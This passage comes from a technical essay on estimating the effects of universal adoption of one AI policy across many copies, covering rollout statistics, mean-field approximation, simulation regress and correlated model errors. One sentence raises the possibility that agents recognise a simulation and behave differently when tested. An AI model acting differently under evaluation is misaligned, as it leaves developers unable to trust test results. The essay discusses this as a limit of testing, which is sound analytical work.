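The last two rules both give a total utility of 4, so a developer who looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer either. Scoring each position separately would show that one rule leaves the poorer player worse off.

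The equal-gain rule has drawbacks. It requires comparing one player's utility with another's, which many economists think has no clear meaning. It can also match one action with several others. In the example, the rule treats a payment of 0.1875 by the poorer player as "alike" to a payment of 1.8125 by the richer player and to a payment of 0.1875 by the richer player. The smaller payment would leave both players worse off by the same amount. Grillo picks the larger payment because both players prefer it.

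Other economists define likeness differently. John Roemer counts players as acting alike if they change their payments by the same proportion, or by the same amount. Marc Bilodeau and Nicolas Gravel show that one can sort payments into equivalent classes so that everyone pays in proportion to what the public good is worth to them. In Grillo's example, Roemer's proportional version and Bilodeau and Gravel's method both lead to the half-of-income result, which the poorer player has reason to refuse.

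For exact copies, the policy usually settles what counts as doing the same thing. "Pay half your budget" and "pay 0.5" are different policies, and a developer can simulate both. The developer needs a likeness relation when they have only one agent's action to go on, or want to include other companies' agents that have different budgets and options. No choice of relation seems neutral in those cases, so it makes sense to run the simulation under two or three definitions and see whether the conclusion changes.

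### How many rollouts are enough

If universal adoption does serious harm in 1 rollout out of 1,000, the probability that n independent rollouts show no such harm is 0.999ⁿ. A developer who ran five rollouts, as Kwon and colleagues did for each map, would miss the harm 99.5% of the time. Five were enough for Kwon and colleagues because they wanted an average and their agents behaved almost deterministically. Even with 1,000 rollouts, a developer would miss the harm 37% of the time. Seeing it at least once takes 2,995 rollouts for a 95% chance and 4,603 for a 99% chance.

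A developer needs many rollouts to measure how likely the harm is. The standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of rollouts. With p = 0.001 and 1,000 rollouts, the standard error is about 0.001, as large as the probability. Reducing it to a tenth of the probability takes about 100,000 rollouts.

The average score can mislead even more. Say that every rollout gains 5, but the rare harm subtracts 10,000. The true average is 5 − 10 = −5, so the policy is bad. In the 37% of cases where 1,000 rollouts show no harm, the estimated average is +5. The scores are all the same, so an error estimate based on their spread is zero.

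If n rollouts show no harm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the probability of harm per rollout is below about 3/n. After 1,000 rollouts without harm, this limit is 0.3%, which still allows an expected loss of 30 per rollout, six times the gain. If each rollout represents one day, a harm with a 1 in 1,000 chance per rollout has a 31% chance of happening within a year.

A rollout with 10,000 copies still counts as one observation of this kind of harm, because the copies cause it together.

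A developer who knows when the harm is likely needs fewer rollouts if they start in those situations. Suppose the harm happens only on days when an online archive publishes new data. One day in 100 is like this, and the probability of harm on such a day is 1 in 10. Running 1,000 rollouts of these days would produce about 100 cases of harm. Multiplying the frequency of harm in these rollouts by 1/100 gives an estimate of 0.001, with a standard error a little under 10% of the estimate. Ordinary rollouts would need about 100 times as many runs to be as precise. The method fails if the developer is wrong about which days are dangerous.

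### What more rollouts cannot correct

All these calculations assume the simulator is accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification using Simulation Output* (2023) distinguishes between error caused by too few runs and error caused by too little real-world data about the simulator's inputs. More runs reduce only the first.

In the archive example, a million rollouts with independent requests and an average of ten downloads at once would put the probability of overload at 4.9%, give or take 0.02 percentage points. That margin covers only the random error from running a finite number of rollouts. If the average was estimated from a log of 2,000 tasks, it is uncertain enough that the true probability could easily be 0.2% or 24%.

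The developer can estimate this error with the bootstrap, which means resampling the log many times, re-estimating the average from each resample, and rerunning the simulation to see how much the result varies. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) develops a bootstrap method that also measures how much of the total uncertainty comes from the inputs. If nearly all of it does, the developer should collect a longer log instead of buying more computing time.

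The bootstrap can't reveal mistakes in the simulator's rules, because every rerun repeats them. The water-fetching agents plan as if the others were standing still, so they probably collide more often than people would, and running five million simulations per map wouldn't correct that. A pilot can expose some of these mistakes if the developer compares its results with a simulation of the same size. But if five copies fish without trouble in the pilot, that result fits a simulator in which the lake collapses at six users as well as one in which it collapses at sixty.

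The copies may also recognize that they are in a simulation and behave differently because of it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers the objection that a capable enough agent could always find some experiment that reveals the simulation. If the objection is right, the rollouts would measure how the policy behaves when it is being tested, no matter how many the developer ran.

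### Policies that simulate their own copies

Policy substitution has another problem if the agent itself decides by simulating what its copies will do, because the simulations never end. Each of the twenty copies at the lake would simulate the nineteen others, and each of those simulated copies would simulate nineteen more. That makes 361 simulated copies at the second level and 6,859 at the third.

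More computing power wouldn't solve this. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that two programs that each run the other will loop forever. They also show that perfect prediction can be contradictory, using a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic and each correctly predicts the other, the player due to lose will switch, making the other's prediction false.

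The simplest way to avoid the regress is to hold the candidate policy fixed. The simulated copies follow a rule such as "use the hook with probability x" without predicting what the others will do. Only the test outside the simulation compares the results. Kwon and colleagues avoided the regress in the same way, since their agents plan around the others without simulating them. In the lake example, trying different values of x would show that the best is about 6.4%, which gives an expected total utility of +1.

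Holding the policy fixed gives the right answer if all the copies then adopt the winning policy. If each copy runs the test on slightly different information, they may adopt different policies, leading to an outcome that nobody simulated. It's safer for the developer to run the test once and install the winning policy in every copy.

Limiting the depth of the simulations also ends the regress, but the answer can depend on the limit. Suppose each copy uses the hook if it predicts that fewer than five others will, and that copies at the deepest level leave the hook alone. With one level of simulation, every copy predicts that no others will use the hook, so all twenty use it and the fish die. With two levels, every copy predicts that the other nineteen will use it, so none do. With three levels, all twenty use it again. The result keeps alternating as levels are added.

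The depth can also be random. In a design by Oesterheld, a program answers at once with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent. With two players, this always stops eventually. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that a program with two opponents to simulate starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. For small ε this is more than one, so the simulations may never end. By the same reasoning, each copy at the lake starts 19(1 − ε) new simulations on average. These are certain to end only if ε is at least 18/19, which means the copies answer without simulating anyone at least about 95% of the time.

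Cooper and colleagues prevent endless simulation by letting all the programs read the same random sequence, which fixes a common depth. Each program simulates the others only at smaller depths, so the process stops.

A limit that the agents know about may also change how they behave. Kovarik and colleagues study two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before acting, the agents watch a simulation of themselves playing. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, the real agents still defect, because they know they are real when they see one. If simulations can contain further simulations, with a 1% chance of stopping at each level, the game is equivalent to one repeated without a fixed end, and cooperation becomes possible. If the simulation budget is limited, the game is equivalent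 to a finitely repeated one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated 100 times, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

The remaining option is to search for a fixed point, a prediction that stays true when every copy acts on it. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one always exists if predictions can be probabilities. Their reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random when a definite answer would make itself false. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same device to stop the regress that arises when players reason about one another.

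A fixed point need not be unique or good. Suppose each copy at the lake uses the hook whenever one more user would raise expected total utility, which is the case as long as the chance of exactly five other users is below 1 in 200. If all the copies use the hook with the same probability, their predictions and actions agree at three values:

| Probability that each copy uses the hook | Effect of one more user | Expected total utility |
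|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 0 | +1 |
| 57% | 0 | −188 |
| 100% | +1 | −180 |

If every copy predicted 100%, they would all be right, and each would also be right that its own hook does no further damage. The theory doesn't determine which of the three rows occurs. Fallenstein and colleagues show that their agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for any Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. Comparing fixed candidate policies finds the 6.4% directly, which seems to me a strong reason to prefer that method.

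An agent might instead treat its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealized agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in the world. Such an agent can learn that others built from the same base model tend to act as it does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to match its choice, so it cooperates. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because neither player's choice causes the other's, and philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is correct. A developer who installs one policy in every copy doesn't have to settle that dispute, because the developer's choice of policy causes every copy's behavior.

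## Replacing a large population with a distribution

A simulation of 10,000 copies keeps a separate record for each one, but the outcome often depends only on how many copies are in each state. If some copies are waiting for a computing service, for example, it makes no difference which ones they are. The mean-field method therefore replaces the individual records with the share of the population in each state, and calculates how these shares change when every copy follows the policy.

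If the copies are interchangeable, tracking only how many are in each state, rather than which ones, loses no accuracy. *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality* (Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara, 2023) explains why. Two arrangements with the same number of agents in every state are reorderings of each other. Because the agents follow the same rules and their private randomness has the same distribution, both arrangements give the same probabilities for the next counts. With 100 agents and four states, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ arrangements but only 176,851 sets of counts.

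The method becomes approximate when it also ignores chance variation in those numbers. If 5,000 copies each toss a fair coin, the number of heads has a mean of 2,500 and a standard deviation of about 35, but the mean-field method treats it as exactly 2,500. If N copies toss independently, the standard deviation as a share of the population shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the shares would be exact for an infinite population.

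### The update under a common policy

In *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, Gu, Guo, Wei and Xu give the rule by which the shares change when every agent follows the same policy:

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μₜ(s) hₜ(a|s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ, νₜ)

- μₜ(s) is the share of the population in state s at step t.
- hₜ(a|s) is the probability that a copy in state s takes action a. It comes from the common policy π, which can respond to the copy's own state and to the distribution μₜ.
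- νₜ(a) is the share of the whole population taking action a, which is Σₛ μₜ(s) hₜ(a|s).
- P is the probability that a copy in state s that takes action a moves to state s′, given what the rest of the population is doing.

Each product in the sum is the share of the population that is in s, takes action a and moves to s′. Adding the products over all states and actions gives the total share that arrives in s′.

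The value of the policy is the average discounted reward per copy:

v^π(μ₀) = r(μ₀, h₀) + γ r(μ₁, h₁) + γ² r(μ₂, h₂) + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and r is the population's average reward in one step:

r(μ, h) = Σₛ Σₐ μ(s) h(a|s) r̃(s, a, μ, ν)

A single copy's reward, r̃, can depend on what all the other copies do, and it has to include any harm to people outside the population.

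As in policy substitution, the developer also runs a baseline policy b from the same start and subtracts its value. The estimated effect on total utility is N[v^π(μ₀) − v^b(μ₀)].

Each copy still acts and moves at random, but the update itself contains no random draw, so one run gives the value. (Shared randomness, such as a power cut, would make the shares random again.)

*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) uses a cybersecurity example in which each computer is defended or undefended, and infected or susceptible, giving four possible states. The common policy sets the probability, in each state, that a computer requests a change to its protection status. The average cost in a step is the share of defended computers times the price of protection, plus the share of infected computers times the penalty for infection. The shares of computers in the four states therefore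 describe the whole network, whatever its size.

### A shared service, worked by hand

Suppose half of all copies are waiting for a shared service and the other half have finished with it. At each step, a share x of the population sends a request. Each request succeeds with probability 1 − 2x, or with probability zero if that is negative, and a copy whose request succeeds joins those that have finished. (All the numbers are invented.)

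With two states, one number is enough to describe the population, the share w that is still waiting. If each waiting copy sends a request with probability h, then x = hw and the update becomes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − x(1 − 2x)

If the policy is "send a request at every step", then h = 1 and x = 0.5. Every request fails. The same copies are still waiting at the next step and all try again, so the service never serves any of them.

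If the policy is "send a request with probability one half", the queue clears:

| Step | Share waiting | Share sending a request | Chance of success | Share served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 63% | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.129 | 74% | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.162 | 0.081 | 84% | 0.068 |

Suppose each step of waiting carries a penalty of 1 for a copy, with γ = 0.9. If every copy always sends a request, the average penalty is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If every copy sends a request half the time, the average is about 1.28. Doing nothing also gives 5, so the copies gain nothing if they all adopt the eager policy and about 3.72 each if they all adopt the restrained one.

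A test on one copy would give the opposite ranking. If one copy out of 10,000 sends a request, it succeeds with probability 0.9998. Its penalty is then 1 for a single step of waiting instead of 10 for waiting forever, so it gains almost 9. Half the population is waiting, so applying this gain to every waiting copy predicts that the eager policy gains about 4.5 per copy on average. The restrained policy would look slightly worse, because a lone copy that tosses a coin before each request waits longer for no benefit.

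The result for the eager policy depends heavily on the starting point. With h = 1, the update simplifies to wₜ₊₁ = 2wₜ². If 49% of copies are waiting at the start instead of 50%, 2% of the first requests succeed, which makes the next round slightly less crowded, and after eight steps only 0.3% of the population is still waiting. A developer should therefore run the update from many starting distributions, which is easy because each run takes a few multiplications per step.

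### What the calculation costs

Carmona and Laurière compare using a distribution with simulating N agents one by one. Each step of the simulation takes on the order of N² operations if the program calculates every agent's effect on every other, but on the order of N if the agents respond only to a few averages. For 10,000 copies, that is roughly 100 million operations in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The simulation also has to be repeated to average out the random draws.

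The number of products in each mean-field update is the number of states squared, times the number of actions, regardless of N. That is 8 products per step for the shared service and 32 for the four-state computers, if they have two possible actions.

The saving disappears if there are too many states. A copy with twenty yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 possible states, and the full update with two actions would need about 2 × 10¹² multiplications per step. Simulating 10,000 such copies would take far less computation. The method therefore suits cases where a developer can sort the copies' situations into a few classes without losing anything that affects the outcome.

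Searching for the best policy is much harder than evaluating a given one. Gu and colleagues start from Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is in each state. For N agents under one controller, their bound on the data Q-learning needs grows exponentially with N, because the controller has to explore the combined states and actions of all agents. If each of 50 agents has two states and two actions, there are 4⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

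The mean-field version learns values for whole distributions, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of agents, N. But it has to cover the possible distributions and policies with a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of states times the number of actions. At a spacing of 0.1, the grid needs on the order of 10³ points for two states and two actions, 10⁷ for four states and two actions, and 10⁴⁹ for ten states and five actions.

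Bayraktar and colleagues suggest a grid of the distributions that a smaller number of agents could form. With 20 agents and four states, the grid has 1,771 points. They prove limits on how much performance using this grid loses, provided the dynamics and costs change smoothly enough.

### How far N agents can be from the limit

The main theoretical support for using a mean field in place of N copies is a theorem of Gu and colleagues. Let u_N^π(μᴺ) be the expected discounted reward per agent when N agents follow policy π from a starting distribution μᴺ. The theorem compares it with the mean-field value from the same start:

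|u_N^π(μᴺ) − v^π(μᴺ)| ≤ C/√N

The same C holds for every policy that meets the conditions, which is useful to a developer who wants to compare several. The theorem's conditions are:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The agents are interchangeable, and each one depends on the others only through the population's distributions of states and actions.
- Given those distributions, the agents draw their actions and next states independently.
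- An agent's reward never exceeds a fixed size R̃, and changes by at most L_r for each unit of change in the distributions.
- The probabilities of moving between states change by at most L_P for each unit of change in the distributions.
- The action probabilities in the policy change by at most L_Π for each unit of change in the distribution of states.
- γ(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) < 1.

The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, so moving 1% of the population from one state to another changes the distribution by 0.02. C depends on the quantities in the list and grows with the square roots of the numbers of states and actions, but it doesn't depend on N. (An earlier proof contained an error, which other researchers spotted. Correcting it also gave the present, slower growth with the number of states and actions.)

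The proof follows the expected distance δₜ between the actual distribution of the N agents and the mean-field distribution. At the start this is zero. At each step, the agents' random actions and moves add an error of order 1/√N, because independent deviations mostly cancel out. The error from earlier steps can also grow, because agents who face a slightly different crowd act and move with slightly different probabilities. Together,

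δₜ₊₁ ≤ kδₜ + c/√N

where k = (2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) is the most by which an existing error can grow in one step, and c doesn't depend on N. After t steps, the distance is at most c(kᵗ − 1)/(k − 1) divided by √N. The value gives step t a weight of γᵗ, so the weighted errors add up to a finite total if γk is below 1. This is where the last condition comes from.

That condition is hard to meet. In the shared-service example, moving 1% of the population from holding back to sending a request lowers the chance of success by 2 percentage points, so L_P is 2. Then k is 5 even for a policy that ignores the crowd, and γ would have to be below 0.2, whereas the calculation above used 0.9. With γ = 0.99, which is common in reinforcement learning, L_P would have to be below about 0.005. The copies would then hardly affect one another, and the developer would have little reason to test universal adoption.

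If this condition fails but the others hold, the value for N agents still approaches the mean-field value as N grows, but the theorem no longer guarantees the 1/√N rate. The value still converges because the bound on the error after any fixed number of steps holds for every γ, and rewards in the distant future count for little.

The factor k is also a worst case. In the service example, errors at most double in each step under the eager policy and don't grow under the restrained policy.

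The restrained policy also shows how loose the bound can be. With γ = 0.1, which the theorem covers, C is about 3, so for 100 copies the bound allows an error of 0.3 in an average cost of 0.54. The true error is much smaller. If exactly half the copies are waiting at the start, the expected share still waiting after one step is 0.375 + 1/(4N), which is 0.3775 for 100 copies and 0.375 in the limit.

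Individual runs vary more than this. Across runs, the share of copies waiting after one step has a standard deviation of 0.025 with 100 copies and 0.0025 with 10,000, so the variation shrinks like 1/√N. The error in the average shrinks faster, like 1/N, because runs that come out too high nearly cancel those that come out too low. The mean-field value leaves out the variation between runs, which matters to a developer who cares about the worst runs as well as the average.

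The theorem's error bound of C/√N also applies to the average per copy, so the error in the total can be up to C√N. If C is 3 and there are 10,000 copies, the bound is 0.03 per copy and 300 in total. An error of 300 is small next to a total effect of 37,000, but it would matter if the totals for two policies differed by only a few hundred.

### What the wider theory covers

Carmona and Laurière's June 2026 monograph shows that no single error rate applies to every use of a mean field. If the agents are independent apart from shared shocks, the average of one bounded quantity, such as the share of copies waiting, typically differs from its limit by about 1/√N in a single run of N agents. Estimating the whole distribution is harder, and the error rate generally depends on the dimension of the state.

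In the linear-quadratic model, where states change linearly and costs are quadratic, the error in the expected cost is provably at most a constant divided by N. The constant depends on the policy's cost and on the noise, so it can be large. As in the service example, the error in an expected value can shrink faster than the variation between runs.

They also state a more general result, without a rate of convergence. It assumes a fixed policy that chooses actions from the random draws made so far, continuous dynamics, and continuous, bounded costs. As N grows, each agent's path then converges to its path in the infinite population, the agents' distribution converges to the mean field, and the average cost converges too. Mathematicians call this "propagation of chaos" because agents that influence one another become independent in the limit, apart from any shocks they share. The result does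 not require a condition linking γ to the strength of the interaction.

All these results assume that agents are interchangeable and that each has little influence on the rest. According to Carmona and Laurière, extensions to unequal agents are rare and usually divide the population into a few groups.

### A test on a congested data link

Gu and colleagues also tested a mean-field policy on a finite number of agents in a simulation of network traffic. Many senders share one data link, which can carry 0.4 packets per sender in each round. If the average sending rate F exceeds 0.4, each packet is lost with probability (F − 0.4)/F, and its sender has to try again. The reward increases with the amount sent and decreases with delays and losses.

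The researchers learned a policy from a simulator of the infinite population and then gave it to groups of 5 to 100 senders. They measured the average reward over 30 rounds from 500 random starting states, with γ = 0.5.

With more than 40 senders, this policy did better than the three other methods tested. Deep PPQ did best with fewer than 35 senders, but got worse as the number increased. PCC-VIVACE, a decentralized method, did worst. The third method, MFQ, also uses a mean field, but it rounds each distribution to the nearest grid point.

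The policy's reward depended on how the researchers rounded to the grid. With at least 65 senders, the average reward was 1.4 when they took a weighted average over nearby grid points, and 1.07 when they used only the nearest one. A poor result from a mean-field calculation can therefore come from the numerical method instead of the approximation itself.

The comparison is between learning methods, so it supports the theorem only indirectly. It shows that a policy designed for infinitely many senders can work well for 40 to 100. A developer predicting the effect of universal adoption would care more about the difference between the predicted value and the value the finite group achieved.

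The experiment also seems to lie outside the theorem's conditions. Just above the link's capacity, increasing the average sending rate by 0.01 raises the probability of loss by about 0.025. This makes L_P at least 1.25, but the theorem requires it to be below 0.5 when γ = 0.5. The good results are therefore some evidence that mean-field policies work in cases the theorem doesn't cover, though only in one simulated network.

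### A given policy, the best policy and an equilibrium

A developer can use the same equations to answer three questions, but only the first is about universal adoption. The first is what happens if every copy follows a particular policy. The answer is v^π, and calculating it involves no optimization. Mean-field control addresses the second question, which is what common policy has the highest value. A mean-field game addresses the third, which is where the population ends up if each agent chooses what is best for itself.

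Carmona and Laurière distinguish mean-field control from mean-field games by who chooses the policy. In mean-field control, one planner chooses the policy for everyone and accounts for how that choice changes the distribution. In a mean-field game, each agent chooses its own best response to the population's behavior, which it treats as given because no single agent can noticeably affect it. The population is in equilibrium when these responses together produce the behavior that everyone took as given.

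Suppose drivers choose between two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it. If a share p takes the narrow road, the average travel time is

60(1 − p) + 60p²

A policy that sends each driver down the narrow road with probability 0.8 gives an average travel time of 50.4 minutes. The best common policy uses a probability of 0.5. Half the drivers then take 60 minutes and the other half take 30, for an average of 45.

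If each driver chooses individually, the even split doesn't last, because anyone on the wide road could save 30 minutes by switching. The narrow road remains faster until every driver is on it. The equilibrium is p = 1, where everyone takes 60 minutes. Each driver has made the best choice available, but the average trip is 15 minutes longer than under the even split.

The same method applies to the shared service. If a share x of the population sends a request in a given step, the share served is x(1 − 2x), which is highest when x is 0.25. When a share w is waiting, the best common policy is therefore for each waiting copy to send a request with probability 0.25/w, or with certainty if w is 0.25 or less. Starting from 0.5, the share waiting falls to 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.031 over four steps.

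If a request carries no penalty and each copy chooses for itself, sending one is never worse than not sending one, and it is better whenever the request could succeed. In the only equilibrium, every waiting copy sends a request at every step, so the queue never moves.

| Question | Two roads: average travel time | Shared service: average discounted cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a given common policy | 50.4 minutes (narrow road with probability 0.8) | 1.28 (request with probability ½) |
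| Best common policy | 45 minutes | 1.15 |
| Equilibrium of individual choices | 60 minutes | 5 |

Confusing these questions can make a developer either too optimistic or too pessimistic. A forecast of 45 minutes assumes that the copies will keep to the even split, which is reasonable if the policy is fixed, but not if each copy keeps learning to shorten its own user's trip. A forecast of 60 minutes for a fixed policy assumes a conflict between copies that the policy doesn't allow. The equilibrium is still a useful warning of what could happen if a later update let each copy optimize for its own user.

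### Following a policy that depends on the crowd

The best policy for the service requires each copy to know what share of the population is waiting. *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (Bayraktar and Kara, 2024) considers two ways to provide this information. The agents can observe the distribution as they go along, or they can calculate it in advance from a model. Calculating it in advance is possible because, without shared randomness, the distribution in an infinite population follows a fixed path.

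Calculating in advance means the copies don't need to communicate. In the service example, each copy could carry a schedule of probabilities: ½, then ⅔, then 1. But if more copies are waiting at the start than the developer expected, they will send too many requests, and nothing in the schedule will correct the error. Observing the population avoids that problem, and Bayraktar and colleagues show that tracking a small part of it can be nearly as good as tracking all of it. With a random sample of 400 copies, the standard error of the estimated share waiting is at most 2.5 percentage points.

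A single policy for every copy can be the wrong choice when there are few copies. Bayraktar and Kara give an example with two agents, who each choose between positions 0 and 1 and do best when they are in different places. If they start in the same place and follow the same policy, they draw their next positions from the same probabilities and end up together at least half the time. If one agent is told to go to 0 and the other to 1, they always end up apart. The problem disappears in an infinite population, because if every agent tosses a coin, exactly half go to each position.

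In the two-road example, the difference shrinks quickly as the number of drivers grows. If N drivers each toss a coin, their expected average travel time is 45 + 15/N minutes, which is 52.5 minutes for two drivers and 45.15 for a hundred. A developer with two copies should assign them different roads, which gives an average of exactly 45 minutes. With a hundred copies, assigning roads would save only about nine seconds per trip.

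## When the mean-field estimate goes wrong

*Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* proves that the mean-field error is at most C/√N for N copies when rewards, transitions and policies change smoothly, the copies make their random draws independently, and all of them are interchangeable. A deployment of AI agents can violate any of these conditions. The error sometimes still shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows, but sometimes it remains however many copies there are.

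### Thresholds

Suppose each copy at the lake independently uses the hook with probability 0.2, and the fish collapse if more than 25% of the copies use it. In an infinite population exactly 20% use it, so the fish survive under the mean-field estimate. With 20 copies, an average of four use the hook, but more than five use it about 20% of the time, and the fish collapse. With 1,000 copies, the average is 200 and the probability that more than 250 use it is about 1 in 20,000.

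With the earlier payoffs, where a user gains 1 and every copy loses 10 in a collapse, the mean-field value is 0.2 per copy. That is nearly exact for 1,000 copies, but for 20 copies the true value is about −1.8.

The theorem doesn't apply here because utility jumps at 25%, so there is no finite L_r, the limit on how fast the reward can change with the distribution. A developer could replace the jump with a steep slope, but the guarantee would be weak. When L_r is large, the error bound grows in proportion to it, so doubling the slope requires four times as many copies for the same guarantee. If the collapse also changes what the copies can do next, the transitions jump too, and the theorem's condition on the discount factor fails.

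The closer the expected share p is to the threshold of 0.25, the more copies are needed for the mean-field estimate to be reliable, because the actual share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Reducing the probability of collapse to 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 600 copies if p is 0.2 and roughly 17,000 if p is 0.24. If p is exactly 0.25, more copies make the estimate worse. The probability of collapse rises from 38% with 20 copies to 48% with 1,000 and approaches 50%, while the mean-field answer is still that the fish survive.

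When the copies act independently, the developer can easily correct this by treating the number of users as normally distributed, with the mean-field average Np as the mean and a variance of Np(1 − p). For 20 copies and p = 0.2, the normal curve gives a probability of 0.20 that there are more than 5.5 users, which matches the exact answer.

A policy that changes abruptly at a threshold causes a similar problem. Suppose each of 20 copies takes a shortcut with probability 0.2 on the first day, and on the second day takes it unless more than 25% of the copies did so the day before. In the mean-field calculation, exactly 20% take the shortcut on the first day, so every copy takes it on the second. In about one run in five, however, a small chance variation pushes the first-day share above 25%, and no copy takes the shortcut on the second day.

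### One draw for all copies

Now suppose the copies at the lake share a single random draw. With probability 0.2 they all use the hook, and otherwise none do. The probability of collapse is then 0.2 at any population size. Each copy still uses the hook one time in five, so a developer who studied one copy's log would see no difference from the independent case.

A common draw matters even if the copies follow it on only a few occasions. In the third column below, they do so on one occasion in ten and act independently on the others.

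| Copies | Collapse if all draws are independent | Collapse if one occasion in ten has a common draw | Collapse if every draw is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.020 | 0.2 |

A large population protects against independent randomness but not against shared randomness. With 20 copies, the occasional common draw makes almost no difference, because independent copies already cause a collapse about as often without it. With 1,000 copies, it makes a collapse about 400 times as likely. If those 1,000 copies face the lake once a day for 30 days, the chance of at least one collapse is about 0.15% with independent draws and 45% with the occasional common draw.

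The proof by Gu and colleagues relies on the copies' random deviations from their expected behavior being independent. Each deviation has a limited size, so the average of N independent deviations has a variance of at most 4/N. If all the deviations are the same, their average varies as much as any one of them.

### Why copies may share their draws

A language model usually produces text by sampling, so each copy can have its own randomness. But sampling adds variety only where the model gives more than one action a substantial probability. If a model chooses the same action 99% of the time in a given situation, nearly all the variation in its copies' behavior comes from differences between their situations. Suppose the copies at the lake use the hook whenever the forecast predicts that the fish will bite, which happens on one day in five. They have the same weights and read the same forecast,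 so they all use the hook on the same days.

Prompts and updates work the same way. A developer who adds a sentence to the standard prompt changes every copy's instructions at once. The warning that Ezaki and colleagues added to their prompt put about 96% of their agents on one road. A new version of the weights can also change the whole population overnight. Even the random sampling is the same across copies if the developer gives them all the same seed and the same input.

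Copies that serve different users get more varied inputs and may act almost independently most of the time. The correlation between copies' actions therefore depends on the task and the moment as well as the model. A developer most needs to include in the estimate the rare occasions when every copy reads the same news or encounters the same outage.

### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers have mostly measured correlation between different models, which gives only a rough idea of how copies of one model behave. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly have more options,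 it was 42% compared with 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

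Such agreement can change the result for a whole population. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Shared errors don't explain the whole difference, because the models may rightly agree in rejecting applicants who suit the job badly.

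In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Shared errors also undermine a mean-field estimate, because it relies on the same averaging as a majority vote.

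*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, running each question five times. Each pair of models received a score for how often both gave the same wrong answer. A score of 0 means this happened no more often than expected from the two models' error rates and from how tempting each question's wrong answers are. The maximum score is 1.

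They also estimated how similar the models were from their replies to unrelated open-ended prompts. Two replies that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. After a correction for the mix of characters in the text, the average failure score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The score was nearly the same for pairs at the two ends of the range of differences in meaning (0.141 and 0.139), so a developer seeking a more varied population can't assume that models that express different opinions will also fail at different times. The relationship between shared patterns and failure scores is modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and meaning), and the researchers did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

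These corrected scores are too low for predicting what happens under universal adoption. Tieman and Markou subtract the agreement that comes from a tempting wrong answer because they want to know what two models share beyond it. But a tempting wrong answer would mislead thousands of copies at once, and the lake would collapse whether they erred because of the model or because of the question.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) comes closer to measuring copies of one model, because it uses repeated answers. It makes a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with several Claude models, and all four models got 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, a confidence score based on how consistently each model answered averaged about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. This suggests that repeated runs of one model often make the same mistake,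 though the analysis is exploratory and rests on very few questions. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, who found little variety in one model's outputs. Changing the sampling settings or the prompt did not fix this.

Copies of one model have more in common than two models from the same company, so the correlation between their errors is probably higher than most of these figures. But the figures come mainly from exam questions, so a developer still needs to measure directly how often copies take the same action in the deployed task.

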